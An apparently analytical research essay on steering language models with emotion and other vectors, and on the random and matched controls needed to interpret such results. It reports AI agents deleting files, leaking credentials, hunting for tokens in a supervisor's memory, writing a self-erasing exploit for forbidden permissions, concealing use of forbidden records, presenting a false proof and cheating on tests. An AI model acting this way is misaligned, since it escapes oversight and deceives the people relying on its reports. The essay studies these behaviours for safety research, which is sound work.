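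Luo and colleagues ran the matched comparison in Qwen3-14B, using a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They scaled 320 random vectors so that each produced a divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. None changed the sycophancy score as much as the learned vector did, but on average they produced 26.5% of its effect.

That average is surprising. A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so if reversing a vector reversed its effect, the average over many vectors would be close to zero. Here, disruption tended to push the score the same way regardless of the vector's direction. An agent that cheats less after any sufficiently strong disturbance would show the same pattern, and a control using random vectors matched only by length could fail to detect it.

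### Three controls across four models

Raj tested random directions more broadly, in four models and on seven traits, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for the model's own survival. After choosing each layer and dose on separate data, Raj compared 109 distinct interventions with controls, measuring how much each shifted the probability of one of two prepared answers in the intended direction. The learned vectors shifted it by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 10.5 to 14.4).

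Raj compared each intervention with three kinds of control, using 20 vectors of each kind. The first kind were random vectors of the same length as the learned vector. The learned vector is the average difference between pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the trait and one not. For the second kind, Raj shuffled the labels by reversing each difference with probability one half before averaging. The third kind were random vectors rescaled until the KL divergence they produced on 48 prompts about the other six traits came within 10% of the learned vector's. The table combines Raj's results for the four models.

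| Control | Mean effect of control vectors | Interventions where the learned vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Matched length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Matched KL divergence | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The means near zero could result from large individual effects that cancel, because random and shuffled vectors are as likely to raise a trait as to lower it. Raj also counted a change as positive when it went the intended way, which was up for some interventions and down for others. If disruption always lowered a trait, it would count as positive where the aim was to lower the trait and negative where the aim was to raise it, so much of the effect would disappear from the combined mean. An experiment on calming should therefore report the raw change in cheating under random vectors, separately for positive and negative doses.

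The last column is better evidence because it compares the learned vector with the strongest controls instead of their average. This comparison rules out size as the general explanation for these effects and makes equal disruption an unlikely one. The learned vectors passed less often against shuffled-label controls, especially in Llama 3.1, where they passed in only 17 of 32 cases.

Luo and colleagues offer a likely reason. Shuffling labels ought to leave a vector that has nothing to do with the trait, but in Qwen3-14B a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair *i*, and u the unit vector along the average difference. Each dᵢ has a piece along u, and reversing dᵢ changes the sign of that piece without removing it. With *n* pairs, the piece that survives averaging has a typical size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean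 square, a kind of average size. The whole shuffled vector has a typical length of rms‖dᵢ‖/√n. Rescaling to a standard length divides the first by the second, √n cancels, and the typical size of the cosine is

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms‖dᵢ‖

Collecting more pairs therefore doesn't solve the problem. Here A was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. Many shuffled vectors are partial copies of the learned vector, about half of them reversed. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the learned vector, and all four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with it. A larger effect from such a control is weak evidence against the learned vector, since the control may have worked because it is a partial copy.

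In the same experiment, at equal KL divergence, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the learned vector produced 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. These figures come from one trait at one layer of one model. If calming works similarly, many directions that nobody would call calm could reduce cheating nearly as much as a calm vector, so beating a random vector would not show that calm itself reduces cheating.

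*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an even clearer case. On its scale of effect, the vector for the intended task scored 0.54 in a Qwen model, a random vector of the same length scored 0.18, and a vector made for a different task scored 0.67. In a Llama model, the scores were 0.82, −0.32 and −0.03, in the same order. The random control alone would have suggested that the effect was specific to the intended task in both models. Only the comparison with the other task's vector showed that the effect in Qwen was not specific.

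### Steering towards "automated grading"

Random vectors can also have large effects, and a LessWrong post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, led to an example. The experimenters built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. Positive steering pushes the model towards the script condition, and negative steering pushes it towards the human one.

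Positive steering made the model more willing to take harmful actions in two test scenarios, labelled "murder" and "corporate espionage". It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On real coding tasks, the agent could cheat by looking up the fix in the project's history. It did so in 6 of 100 attempts with negative steering, 11 without steering and 15 with positive steering. The number of turns per attempt increased in the same order, so negative steering reduced persistence as well as cheating. On a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, however, negative steering increased cheating.

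The post had no random-direction control. A commenter repeated some of the tests and added one Gaussian vector of the same length. The table shows how often the agent took the harmful action at each steering strength, with the espionage scenario labeled "Leaking".

| Scenario and vector | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, learned | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Murder, Gaussian | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
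| Leaking, learned | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Leaking, Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Every rate is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per condition. If so, the difference between two rates has a standard error of 8 to 10 percentage points. Between −0.1 and +0.1, the learned vector raised the murder rate by 34 points, about four standard errors. The Gaussian vector raised it by 6 points, which is well within sampling noise, as expected of a control.

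The leaking results at the same strengths look different. The learned vector raised leaking by 16 points, and the Gaussian vector lowered it by 16. Each change is about two standard errors, so either could be mostly noise. In this scenario and at this strength, the learned vector's effect differs from a random vector's only in sign, and a random vector has an even chance of producing an effect with the same sign as the learned vector's.

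At the higher strength, noise no longer plausibly explains the results. Leaking under the Gaussian vector fell from 94% at −0.3 to 48% at +0.3, a gap of nearly six standard errors. Murder fell in both directions, from an average of 69% at the two weak settings to 45% at the two strong ones. This pattern is expected when strong steering damages the agent, though the comment gives no count of broken runs to confirm it. Tripling the positive strength halved the murder rate, so a researcher who had labelled this vector "calm" could have credited calming with the drop.

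The Gaussian vector had almost no effect on the simpler tests. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.853 and 0.857 at the two strong settings, while the learned vector scored 0.881 and 0.796. On a test of reward hacking it scored 17 and 14, while the learned vector scored 5 and 32. A random vector can evidently change what an agent does even when it barely affects short answers. This may be because the harmful action depends on a single decision after a lot of reasoning, so small early disturbances have time to grow. Whatever the reason, researchers need to run random controls on the agent task itself.

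### One draw is not a distribution

Two kinds of chance affect these comparisons. The first is sampling noise, which more runs reduce. Two sets of 50 runs with the same vector can give different rates. The second is the choice of random vector. A thousand runs with the commenter's Gaussian vector would give a precise estimate of its effect on leaking, but wouldn't show whether that effect is typical of random vectors.

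A large effect from a single random vector, like the one seen here, therefore disproves the assumption that random vectors are harmless, but the absence of an effect proves little. If one random vector in four cut cheating as much as calm does, a researcher who tried just one would see no such effect three times out of four. Running the same vector at −0.1 and +0.1 doesn't count as two draws, because small pushes in opposite directions have roughly opposite effects.

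The number of draws also sets a floor on the strength of the evidence. Suppose that the calm vector is nothing special, so that it and *k* random vectors are in effect *k* + 1 draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to produce the largest fall in cheating, so calm comes first with probability 1/(k + 1). If *b* of the random vectors do at least as well as calm, the permutation p-value, which compares calm only by its rank among the draws, is

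p = (1 + b)/(k + 1)

With k random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), which occurs when none of them matches the calm vector's effect. That is 0.5 with one draw, 0.2 with four and 0.1 with nine. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and with exactly 19, calm must have a larger effect than all of them. With 39 draws, one random vector can match or exceed calm, since 2/40 is also 0.05. A researcher could get a smaller p-value from fewer draws by assuming that the effects of random vectors follow a bell curve, but a handful of draws is too few to check that assumption.

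Testing against several kinds of control raises the number of draws needed. Luo and colleagues used three kinds and a significance threshold of 0.01. Their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, so with the 100 draws of each kind they began with, the corrected value could not fall below 3/101, or about 0.03. They needed at least 299 draws of each kind and used 320.

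With 20 random draws, the smallest p-value Raj can get for any one intervention is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after correcting for 109 tests. The 97.5th percentile of so few draws also lies at or just below the largest value, so a vector no different from random would exceed it 5% to 10% of the time instead of 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these comparisons as descriptive. Still, luck alone would produce about 5 to 10 passes among the 109 interventions, and the learned vectors passed in 105 of them against random vectors of equal length. The interventions are not independent, because many share a vector, but that hardly accounts for a gap of this size. The small number of draws is a problem for claims about a single trait in a single model, and an experiment on calming usually makes just one such claim.

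Testing nineteen vectors with 100 runs each takes 1,900 agent runs, which is expensive when one run can last hundreds of turns. The test remains valid with fewer runs per vector if the calm vector gets as many as each random vector, but it becomes less sensitive. With 25 runs each, sampling noise alone has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so only a large effect of calm would stand out.

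### A ladder of controls for calming

Many explanations remain possible after a comparison with a random vector, so a rigorous test of calming needs several controls, each more similar to the calming vector than the last.

The first control uses at least 19 random vectors of the same length as the calm vector, at both positive and negative doses. If steering with the calm vector reduces cheating more than steering with any of the random ones, the strength of the steering does not explain the result.

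The next control uses random vectors matched to the calm vector for disruption. Researchers would collect ordinary agent prompts that offer no chance to cheat, measure the KL divergence that the calm vector causes on them, and rescale each random vector until it causes the same divergence. If calm steering outperformed these vectors, that would rule out general disturbance of that severity as the explanation, along with most of the case that steering works by making the agent incoherent. The match isn't always possible, and Raj achieved it in only 82% of attempts in Mistral 7B. It also averages over many tokens, while a single wrong token in a tool call is enough to stop an agent from working, so evaluators would still have to count broken runs.

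Steering with an unrelated emotion, such as nostalgia, tests whether the effect comes from the method used to build the vectors. The nostalgia vector is built from the same kind of stories and with the same subtraction as the calm vector, so it shares whatever the method puts into every emotion vector. If calm reduces cheating and nostalgia does not, the effect does not come from emotional content in general. The emotion should have a cosine near zero with calm, given how much a cosine of 0.3 contributed in the sycophancy experiment. Many emotions would be better than one, for the same reason that many random vectors are. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared the effects of several directions on test cheating, and the task badness direction reduced it more than any other they had built independently.

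Tests at this stage should also include non-emotional vectors. The automated-grading vector has a cosine of −0.006 with a relaxed-to-anxious direction, so it contains almost no emotion of that kind, yet it changed the murder rate by 34 points. A large change in harmful behaviour is therefore not evidence that a vector works through feelings or anything like them.

A low-energy direction such as "docile" or "tired" is the hardest control to beat, and the most important for testing whether calming only makes the agent less able to act. Like calm, it should lower arousal, but it has no obvious connection with relief from pressure. If steering toward "tired" cuts cheating as much as steering toward calm, weaker goal pursuit becomes a serious explanation for both results. That explanation is much weaker if only calm cuts cheating.

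Labeling a direction "docile" doesn't guarantee that it lowers an agent's drive. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used "docile" as a placebo, and it changed their agent's task score by only −0.7 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +1.5. A direction that leaves an agent as productive as before can't show how losing agency affects cheating. Researchers should first find a low-energy direction and dose that measurably shorten the agent's efforts on hard, solvable tasks, then compare its effect on cheating with that of the calm direction.

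Tests of calm steering should also look for the same loss of effort. Luo and colleagues show why a second, mirrored test matters. In all four of their comparisons on fresh questions, steering raised the score for resisting users who were wrong, but in three it also lowered the score with users who were right, which suggests contrariness more than better judgement. An agent that cheats less on impossible tasks but also gives up sooner on possible ones would have a similar problem.

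If steering with "tired" and steering with "calm" both work, the result will be hard to interpret because the two vectors probably overlap. Either "calm" acts by lowering energy, or "tired" acts through the calm it contains. Researchers can separate these possibilities by removing the shared part from each vector and steering with what is left. If the cosine between the vectors were 0.8, for example, each remainder would have 60% of its original vector's length (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6) and would need rescaling before a comparison at equal dose.

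The commenter on the automated-grading post did something similar. The original prompts varied two things together: who graded the work (a machine or a human) and what the grade rewarded (correctness or overall quality). The commenter removed the overlap between the two parts and steered with each separately. As steering strength went from −0.1 to +0.1, the murder rate stayed at 72% with the grader part but rose from 56% to 78% with the reward part. The reward-hacking score rose from 12 to 23 with the grader part and fell slightly, from 18 to 15, with the reward part. A calm vector could also be a mixture, with one part reducing blackmail and another reducing effort.

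## Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions more often when researchers added the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026 and withheld it from general release. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if calming an agent only reduced its effort, since the agent would then do less of everything, including damage.

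Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the experiments. A destructive action here is one that is hard to reverse and that the user had not authorised or had ruled out. Examples include deleting files the user never asked the agent to delete, overwriting another developer's branch of the code, changing a live database in response to a question about it, and posting private credentials publicly. The agent was usually trying to finish the user's task, and it took the destructive action to get past an obstacle when it should have stopped to ask.

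### Restarting a session just before the damage

Agents take destructive actions too rarely for ordinary testing to show much. In one simulated evaluation, the final version of Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time. A test would need about 7,800 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. Anthropic therefore began with real sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a model had done something destructive. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive act and had the model continue from there with a vector added to its activations. They then measured how often the continuations contained a destructive tool call, and how often they contained a thinking block, which is reasoning the model can write before it acts.

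This method starts from a rate of destructive actions that steering can either raise or lower. Anthropic restarted similar sessions without steering to compare Mythos Preview with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and both models acted destructively in fewer than half of the samples. By contrast, the blackmail test in Gemma-4-31B started from a rate of 86%. But the method examines only a single step, so it can't show how the rest of the session would have gone. The steering experiments also used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which had more trouble with destructive actions than the final one.

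### Less thinking, more damage

The researchers tried many vectors, including emotion vectors made with Sofroniew and colleagues' method, persona vectors, and features from a sparse autoencoder. Persona vectors come from comparing the model's activity under prompts that assign it different personalities. Three groups of vectors reliably changed the rate of destructive actions. For unsteered sessions, the last column of the table compares how active each group was shortly before a destructive action with how active it was in sessions that continued harmlessly.

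| Vectors | Thinking when added | Destructive actions when added | Activity before unsteered destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Rigour ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | More | Fewer | Lower |

Anthropic plots each steering effect as the rate of destructive actions with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted. This cancels any damage that steering does equally in both directions, so simple incoherence is a poor explanation for the results. But the difference doesn't show how either rate compares with the unsteered one. Suppose the unsteered model acted destructively in 30% of continuations, and the rate fell to 25% with "peaceful" added and to 10% with "peaceful" subtracted. The plotted difference would be +15 points, even though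 adding "peaceful" made the model slightly safer. Anthropic's claim that positive vectors increase destructive behaviour is probably right, since the unsteered sessions also support it, but confirming it would require the unsteered rate, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Anthropic describes no random-direction control for these experiments. Elsewhere in the same card, when it steered against the model's awareness of being tested, it used control vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. A similar control would have been useful here, since the Gaussian vector in the automated-grading experiment greatly changed the rate of harmful actions. An effect shared by a whole group of emotions is harder to attribute to chance, but emotions within a group have similar vectors, so their agreement is weaker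 evidence than the same number of independent results.

The emotions that Anthropic names also differ in arousal, so the effect may not come from pleasantness. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are pleasant and low in arousal, while frustration and paranoia are unpleasant and high in arousal. Steering with "excited" and "gloomy" would help separate the effects of pleasantness and arousal. One incident suggests that low arousal isn't necessary. While an early version of the model was devising a way to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced descriptions of mounting excitement. This was a single episode, and Anthropic warns that the tool can make up details.

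### Lost drive under calm and under distress

Destructive actions rose under "peaceful" steering, which contradicts the simplest version of the lost-agency explanation. The rise is also evidence against more frequent refusal or incoherence as explanations, since either would have lowered the rate.

Steering toward "peaceful" might still reduce agency in a subtler way, by making the agent put in less effort. Deleting a file takes one line, whereas finding out who owns it may take several steps, so an agent making less effort might skip the thinking and take the quickest route. In the blackmail test, by contrast, the easiest thing to do is nothing. Tasks with no destructive shortcut would help show whether "peaceful" reduces effort.

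Lost agency may better explain the results under the distress-like vectors. With frustration or paranoia added, the model thought more and did less damage. Anthropic compares this with the rumination and weakened sense of agency people experience in negative moods. If the comparison holds, the drop in destructive actions under frustration is as ambiguous as the drop in blackmail under calm, because an agent that stopped to worry and then got nothing done would look safe in both tests.

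The published steering results cover only thinking blocks and destructive calls, so they can't show whether adding frustration makes the agent more careful or merely less useful. Anthropic could have tested this by adding frustration in the simulated evaluation where the final model scored 0.3%. That evaluation also counts an agent as ineffective if it refuses before establishing that there is a risk, or if it gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. The final model was ineffective in another 0.5% of cases.

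### Emotion or deliberation

Anthropic's interpretation is that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which usually leads it to consider the risks. Another possibility is that deliberation prevents the destructive actions, and emotion vectors are just one of several ways to change how much the model deliberates.

The rigour vectors support the second reading, since they aren't emotions but had the same effects as the negative emotions. "Cautious" is weak evidence because caution could reduce destructive actions directly, as could paranoia. "Perfectionist" and "analytical" are better evidence because neither is mainly about avoiding danger. Anthropic also found that thinking before acting generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently by making their risks more salient.

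Some arithmetic shows how to test whether deliberation accounts for the whole effect. Let T be the share of continuations in which the model thinks first, d₁ the rate of destructive actions in those continuations, and d₀ the rate in the rest. The overall rate is

P = T d₁ + (1 − T) d₀

If steering changes how often the model thinks and nothing else, T becomes T′ and the overall rate changes by

ΔP = (T′ − T)(d₁ − d₀)

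As a hypothetical example, suppose the unsteered model thinks first in 60% of continuations, and acts destructively in 10% of those and 50% of the others. Its overall rate of destructive action is 26%. If steering with "peaceful" lowers the share with thinking to 40%, the formula gives a rate of 34%, an increase of 8 points. If the steered model's rate were 45%, the remaining 11 points of the increase would have to come from something else, such as a change in what the model thinks about.

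Even an exact match would not prove that thinking prevented the damage. The model may stop to think mainly when it has already noticed a danger, and it would then have acted more carefully anyway. A stronger test would make the model think in every continuation, or in none, and then steer it. If "peaceful" still increased destructive actions, the vector would also have to work in some way other than changing whether the model thinks. Anthropic found that pleasant emotions affect preferences in Sonnet 4.5, so "peaceful" might make the model favour whatever command it is about to run.

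The unsteered sessions are weaker evidence than they first appear. The researchers compared activity before destructive tool calls with activity before harmless continuations in which the model stopped to think. These two sets differ both in how much harm the model did and in whether it paused, so positive emotion could precede any action the model takes without pausing, harmful or not. A comparison with harmless actions taken without pausing would help show whether positive emotion is linked to harm or to acting without pausing.

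Training also provides evidence for deliberation. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its base model, the version trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. Activity along the emotion vectors was mostly similar in the two, while activity along the rigour vectors was higher in the trained model. In a separate comparison, the trained model took somewhat fewer destructive actions, though it cheated on tasks more. This fits the idea that the model can become less destructive with little change in its emotion-like states. But Anthropic could not trace the changes in behaviour to particular internal mechanisms, so they may be unrelated to the changes in vector activity.

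If steering works by changing how much a model deliberates, the Mythos Preview results are easier to reconcile with those from Sonnet 4.5, where adding calm reduced blackmail and cheating. Sonnet 4.5 had to reason to blackmail or take shortcuts, whereas Mythos Preview tended to do damage when it reasoned too little. Calm could therefore reduce harms that need a plan and increase careless ones. This is a conjecture based on different models, vectors and tasks, and nobody has yet steered one model with one calm vector on both kinds of harm. The "nervous" vector in Sonnet 4.5 offers some support, since it also seems to have restrained the model.

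### Two ways to stop a search for credentials

Another of Anthropic's steering experiments shows that a lower rate of misconduct can hide quite different behaviour. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched the machine for access tokens, read the source code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the live memory of its supervising program. A feature that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals throughout and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the memory.

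Anthropic restarted this session and steered with the feature in both directions. Subtracting the feature reduced the credential hunting. The model pursued the task by ordinary means, and the idea of searching the supervisor's memory never arose. Adding a moderate amount of the feature also reduced the hunting, but in this case the model stopped, wrote that the task was unsafe and refused to continue.

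The two interventions have very different consequences for the user, which the credential-hunting rate alone may not show. An agent that refuses alerts the user that something is wrong, but leaves the task unfinished. An agent that never thinks of looking for credentials may finish the task, but it gives no warning that they were within reach. The agents would also differ on a legitimate job that required inspecting a running program, where one might refuse and the other might overlook the method. Adding calm and subtracting desperation could differ in the same way even if they reduced cheating by the same amount.

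According to Anthropic, the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, so a small amount of steering makes the act more salient and a larger amount triggers a refusal. In some other sessions, moderate steering towards the feature increased misconduct before stronger steering reduced it. In the cases Anthropic describes, the reduction often began well before the doses at which the model's output degraded, although a rise and fall like this would normally suggest that strong steering had damaged the model. Researchers therefore need to count refusals before treating this pattern as evidence of damage.

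The ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature are all unpleasant and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Anthropic takes this result as support for the idea of built-in disapproval, and the result also fits the finding that negative emotions restrained the model. But the top three each have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Most of the feature is something other than emotion, and the refusals may also come from something other than emotion.

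### Desperation over 847 attempts

Taken alone, the model's activity during failed tasks seems to support calming. As in Sonnet 4.5, activity along the "desperate" vector rose when Mythos Preview failed repeatedly, and in some cases it was high before the model cheated. In one test it fell once the model had found a way to cheat.

Anthropic traces two sessions in detail. In one, the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. Activity along "desperate" rose as attempts failed, and stayed high while the model said it was giving up and then carried on. It fell when the model settled for a trivial case in which the free variables were zero. The model reworked this version 56 times, and "desperate" spiked again when the model doubted that the approach would succeed. Activity along "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

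In the other session, the model had to answer a simple question, but the tool it needed for running commands returned no output. It tried 847 times. Activity along "frustrated" peaked early, while activity along "desperate" built up slowly as the model tried stranger workarounds, such as writing its output into file names or sending it out through internet address lookups. Eventually it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer, and activity along "sorry" rose.

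The second session shows that a model can become highly desperate and still report failure honestly. It also shows that persistence isn't always worth protecting. Stopping after 20 attempts would have been better than stopping after 847, even if the model had stopped only because it was pursuing its goal less strongly.

Neither session shows that desperation caused the behaviour, because Anthropic measured the vector but did not steer with it. The order of events is also uncertain, because the plotted values are rolling averages over 500 tokens for the proof and 2,000 for the broken tool. These averages are too coarse to show whether desperation fell just before or just after a decision.

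Anthropic found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 40 cases of "answer thrashing", a rare fault in which the model repeatedly writes a different word from the one intended. On average, "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose at the first mistake and stayed high until the model recovered, while "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and stayed low. So in this model, "calm" falls during ordinary errors as well as misconduct.

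Mythos Preview sometimes cheated when desperation was high, but took destructive actions when positive emotions were relatively high. If both patterns are causal, adding calm to prevent cheating could make destructive actions more likely. A developer would have to measure both behaviors together, since a steering strength chosen to reduce one could increase the other.

### Emotion probes in later system cards

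Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) on two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes continued monitoring of emotion-like activity. For most of the models' later training, researchers ran probes, which measure how active a concept is, on every transcript. A probe for "feeling resigned" flagged a long session in which the model was speeding up low-level code. When the model decided to stop, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced descriptions of tiredness and a growing risk of mistakes, though the model never wrote that it was tired. This is one session, and the tool can hallucinate, but the result suggests what lost drive might look like in a model's internal activity. A similar probe could help show whether calming steering causes a loss of drive.

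A low-energy state does not guarantee good behaviour either. In another session, a probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a coding agent that had found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and not mentioned this in its report.

The steering experiments in the June card concern the model's awareness of graders and of being evaluated, not its emotions. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 have no sections on emotion steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, analyzes the model's internal activity by translating it into words instead of steering it.

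Deliberation may not always prevent harm. The September card describes sessions in which the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the translations suggested that it had decided to take it before it started reasoning. In such a session, the reasoning comes too late to prevent the action, and more of it would not help. Counting thinking blocks, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, would still classify the session as deliberation.

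## Whether the steered direction encodes emotion or situation

Anthropic reported that in Mythos Preview, pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely, while desperation tended to precede cheating. In April 2026, Peiris, of Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy, proposed a single explanation for both results. On this account, emotion vectors mostly represent the kind of situation an agent is in, and steering with one changes behaviour only to the extent that the emotion and the situation overlap.

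### How a situation could pass for an emotion

The argument introduced earlier starts from models' training text, in which people describe situations in emotional words. To predict what a character will do next, a model has to represent the character's circumstances, and Peiris suggests that it then continues the pattern that fits those circumstances. On this account, an agent with narrowing options goes to extremes, one with a clear path pushes through boundaries, and one that has committed a violation hides it when someone may be watching.

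Stories about desperate people also tend to be about running out of options, so the method for making emotion vectors would produce a usable "desperate" vector even in a model with nothing that works like desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that incidental features of their stories probably still affect the vectors. Peiris thinks the problem is more fundamental, because any method that starts from human emotion labels will find whatever correlates with those labels. This claim seems too strong, since researchers could weaken the correlation by writing stories in which calm people run out of options and desperate people have plenty.

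If the vector is a proxy, steering with it still works. Suppose that u is the unit direction that really drives cheating, and that the emotion vector v has a cosine of *c* with it. Steering adds s‖h‖v, which moves the model's state along u by

c s‖h‖

With *c* = 0.3, a dose of 0.1 along the emotion vector affects cheating as much as a dose of 0.03 along u. The rest of the dose goes in directions that don't affect cheating, though they may change the agent's tone. Because the effect is causal and grows with the dose when doses are small, a dose-response curve can't distinguish a proxy from the direction that actually drives cheating.

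A proxy would be a bigger problem for monitoring. The 171 emotion vectors are computed from averages that add up to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. In the cybersecurity model described earlier, which has 2,560 dimensions, a random direction would on average have less than 7% of its squared length inside that span. The model's representation of being watched may not resemble a random direction, but the method doesn't guarantee that the emotion vectors overlap with it, so an agent could be hiding something without any emotion reading changing.

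### Peiris's evidence

Perhaps the best evidence is that "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made Mythos Preview less destructive. According to Peiris, both move the model into a careful, risk-aware context. The change in deliberation discussed earlier would explain the result equally well, without assuming that the directions encode emotions or situations.

Peiris also sees a conflict between the findings on destructive actions and those on cheating. They conflict only if one assumes that unpleasantness itself causes misconduct. In people, anger and fear are both unpleasant, but anger tends to produce confrontation and fear tends to produce flight. The Sonnet 4.5 results had already ruled out that assumption, since, as Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?*, adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail.

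The cases where Sonnet 4.5 cheated while appearing composed are harder to assess. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, adding more of it should have made the model visibly desperate. But desperate people can be methodical, and training may have taught the model to restrain itself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet's later training raised activity along the "brooding" and "reflective" directions and lowered it along "exuberant" and "spiteful". Restraint can't fully explain the composure, though, because the model became agitated when they subtracted calm.

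Adding desperation increased cheating and left the tone composed. Peiris later mistakenly cites the same finding as a case where steering changed the tone of the output and left the behaviour alone. The actual result doesn't support the worry that calming an agent would only make it sound calmer.

The wrong proof in Mythos Preview is weaker evidence, since it is consistent with the vectors encoding either emotion or situation. Peiris calls the rise in the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors anomalous, because the model had achieved nothing. But an emotion would depend on what the model took to be true, and people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The rise also fits Peiris's alternative, that the vectors tracked a shift into presenting finished work.

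Across the models Anthropic tested, emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with pleasantness at −0.14 to 0.22. According to Peiris, Anthropic concluded that the readings reflected engagement more than good feeling. This is a reason to doubt the label on any emotion vector, including "calm".

### Holding the visible situation fixed

Both hypotheses have to explain why steering changes behaviour, so better evidence for emotion would come from experiments that change only the emotion and keep the situation the same. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) comes close to this with seven open-weight models, which wrote text about different zones and later chose between them. In one version, unsteered models wrote all the text. The researchers injected a pleasant or unpleasant direction only while the model built its key-value cache,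 the stored results of processing earlier tokens that it uses when writing later ones. The models' choices shifted in proportion to the amount of steering, even though the visible words were identical.

So the written descriptions of the zones can't explain the choices. The injected direction could still represent something like "things go badly here", which is a fact about a situation. Berg and Kaiser also found that the effect was almost absent in a base model and emerged during preference training, which rewards a model for producing the better of two answers. They take this as a sign that training links pleasantness to the pursuit of goals.

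The effect of steering also depends on which unpleasant direction is used. Jhaveri and colleagues report that in *The Pain Axis* (2026), models almost never chose to harm the user without steering (0–4% of choices). Steering along a "pain" direction raised this to 25–75%, even when the harmful option offered the model nothing. A "fear" vector of the same length had no such effect, so neither unpleasantness in general nor the vector's length explains the result. But the pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Such harm is a situation that would also cause feelings in a person, so this result doesn't settle whether the direction encodes emotion or situation.

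The overlap between emotion and situation may be unavoidable. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) summarises appraisal theory, in which a person evaluates whether an event is new, controllable or caused by someone else, and this evaluation determines the emotion. Running out of options would then be part of what produces desperation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes could read such appraisals from the later layers of a small Llama model, and compares their directions with emotion vectors. If a model first represents the situation, then appraises it, and then activates an emotion concept, the situation and the emotion will correlate even if the emotion affects what the agent does. The dispute is about whether that last stage exists and has such an effect.

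This limits what capability checks can show about calming. Suppose that adding calm cut cheating from 60% to 20% while the agent solved as many solvable tasks as before and tried just as long. That would be good evidence that the agent had not become less able to act, but it would not show that relief from distress caused the drop. The vector might instead have changed how the model represented its situation, from having no way out to being free to stop and report, which would also leave the agent just as competent.

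### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

Peiris's main test uses two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model wrote an exploit that gave it forbidden permissions, and designed the exploit to disable itself after running. In the other, the model accidentally searched too broadly and found the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the number without disclosing this, and widened the confidence interval so the answer wouldn't look suspiciously accurate. Anthropic examined both episodes with sparse autoencoder features and with the tool that translates activity into words. Features for concealment and manipulation were active, but Anthropic published no emotion readings.

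Running emotion probes on these episodes would take little effort. If the readings stayed flat while concealment features were strongly active, that would show that emotion monitoring misses this kind of misconduct. It would be weaker evidence about what causes misconduct in general, because a defender of functional emotions could reply that concealment is unemotional. Peiris expects a functional emotion to persist from the exploit into the cover-up, but Sofroniew and colleagues had already found that emotion vectors follow what is relevant to the next stretch of text, so a reading that faded between the two phases would also fit their account.

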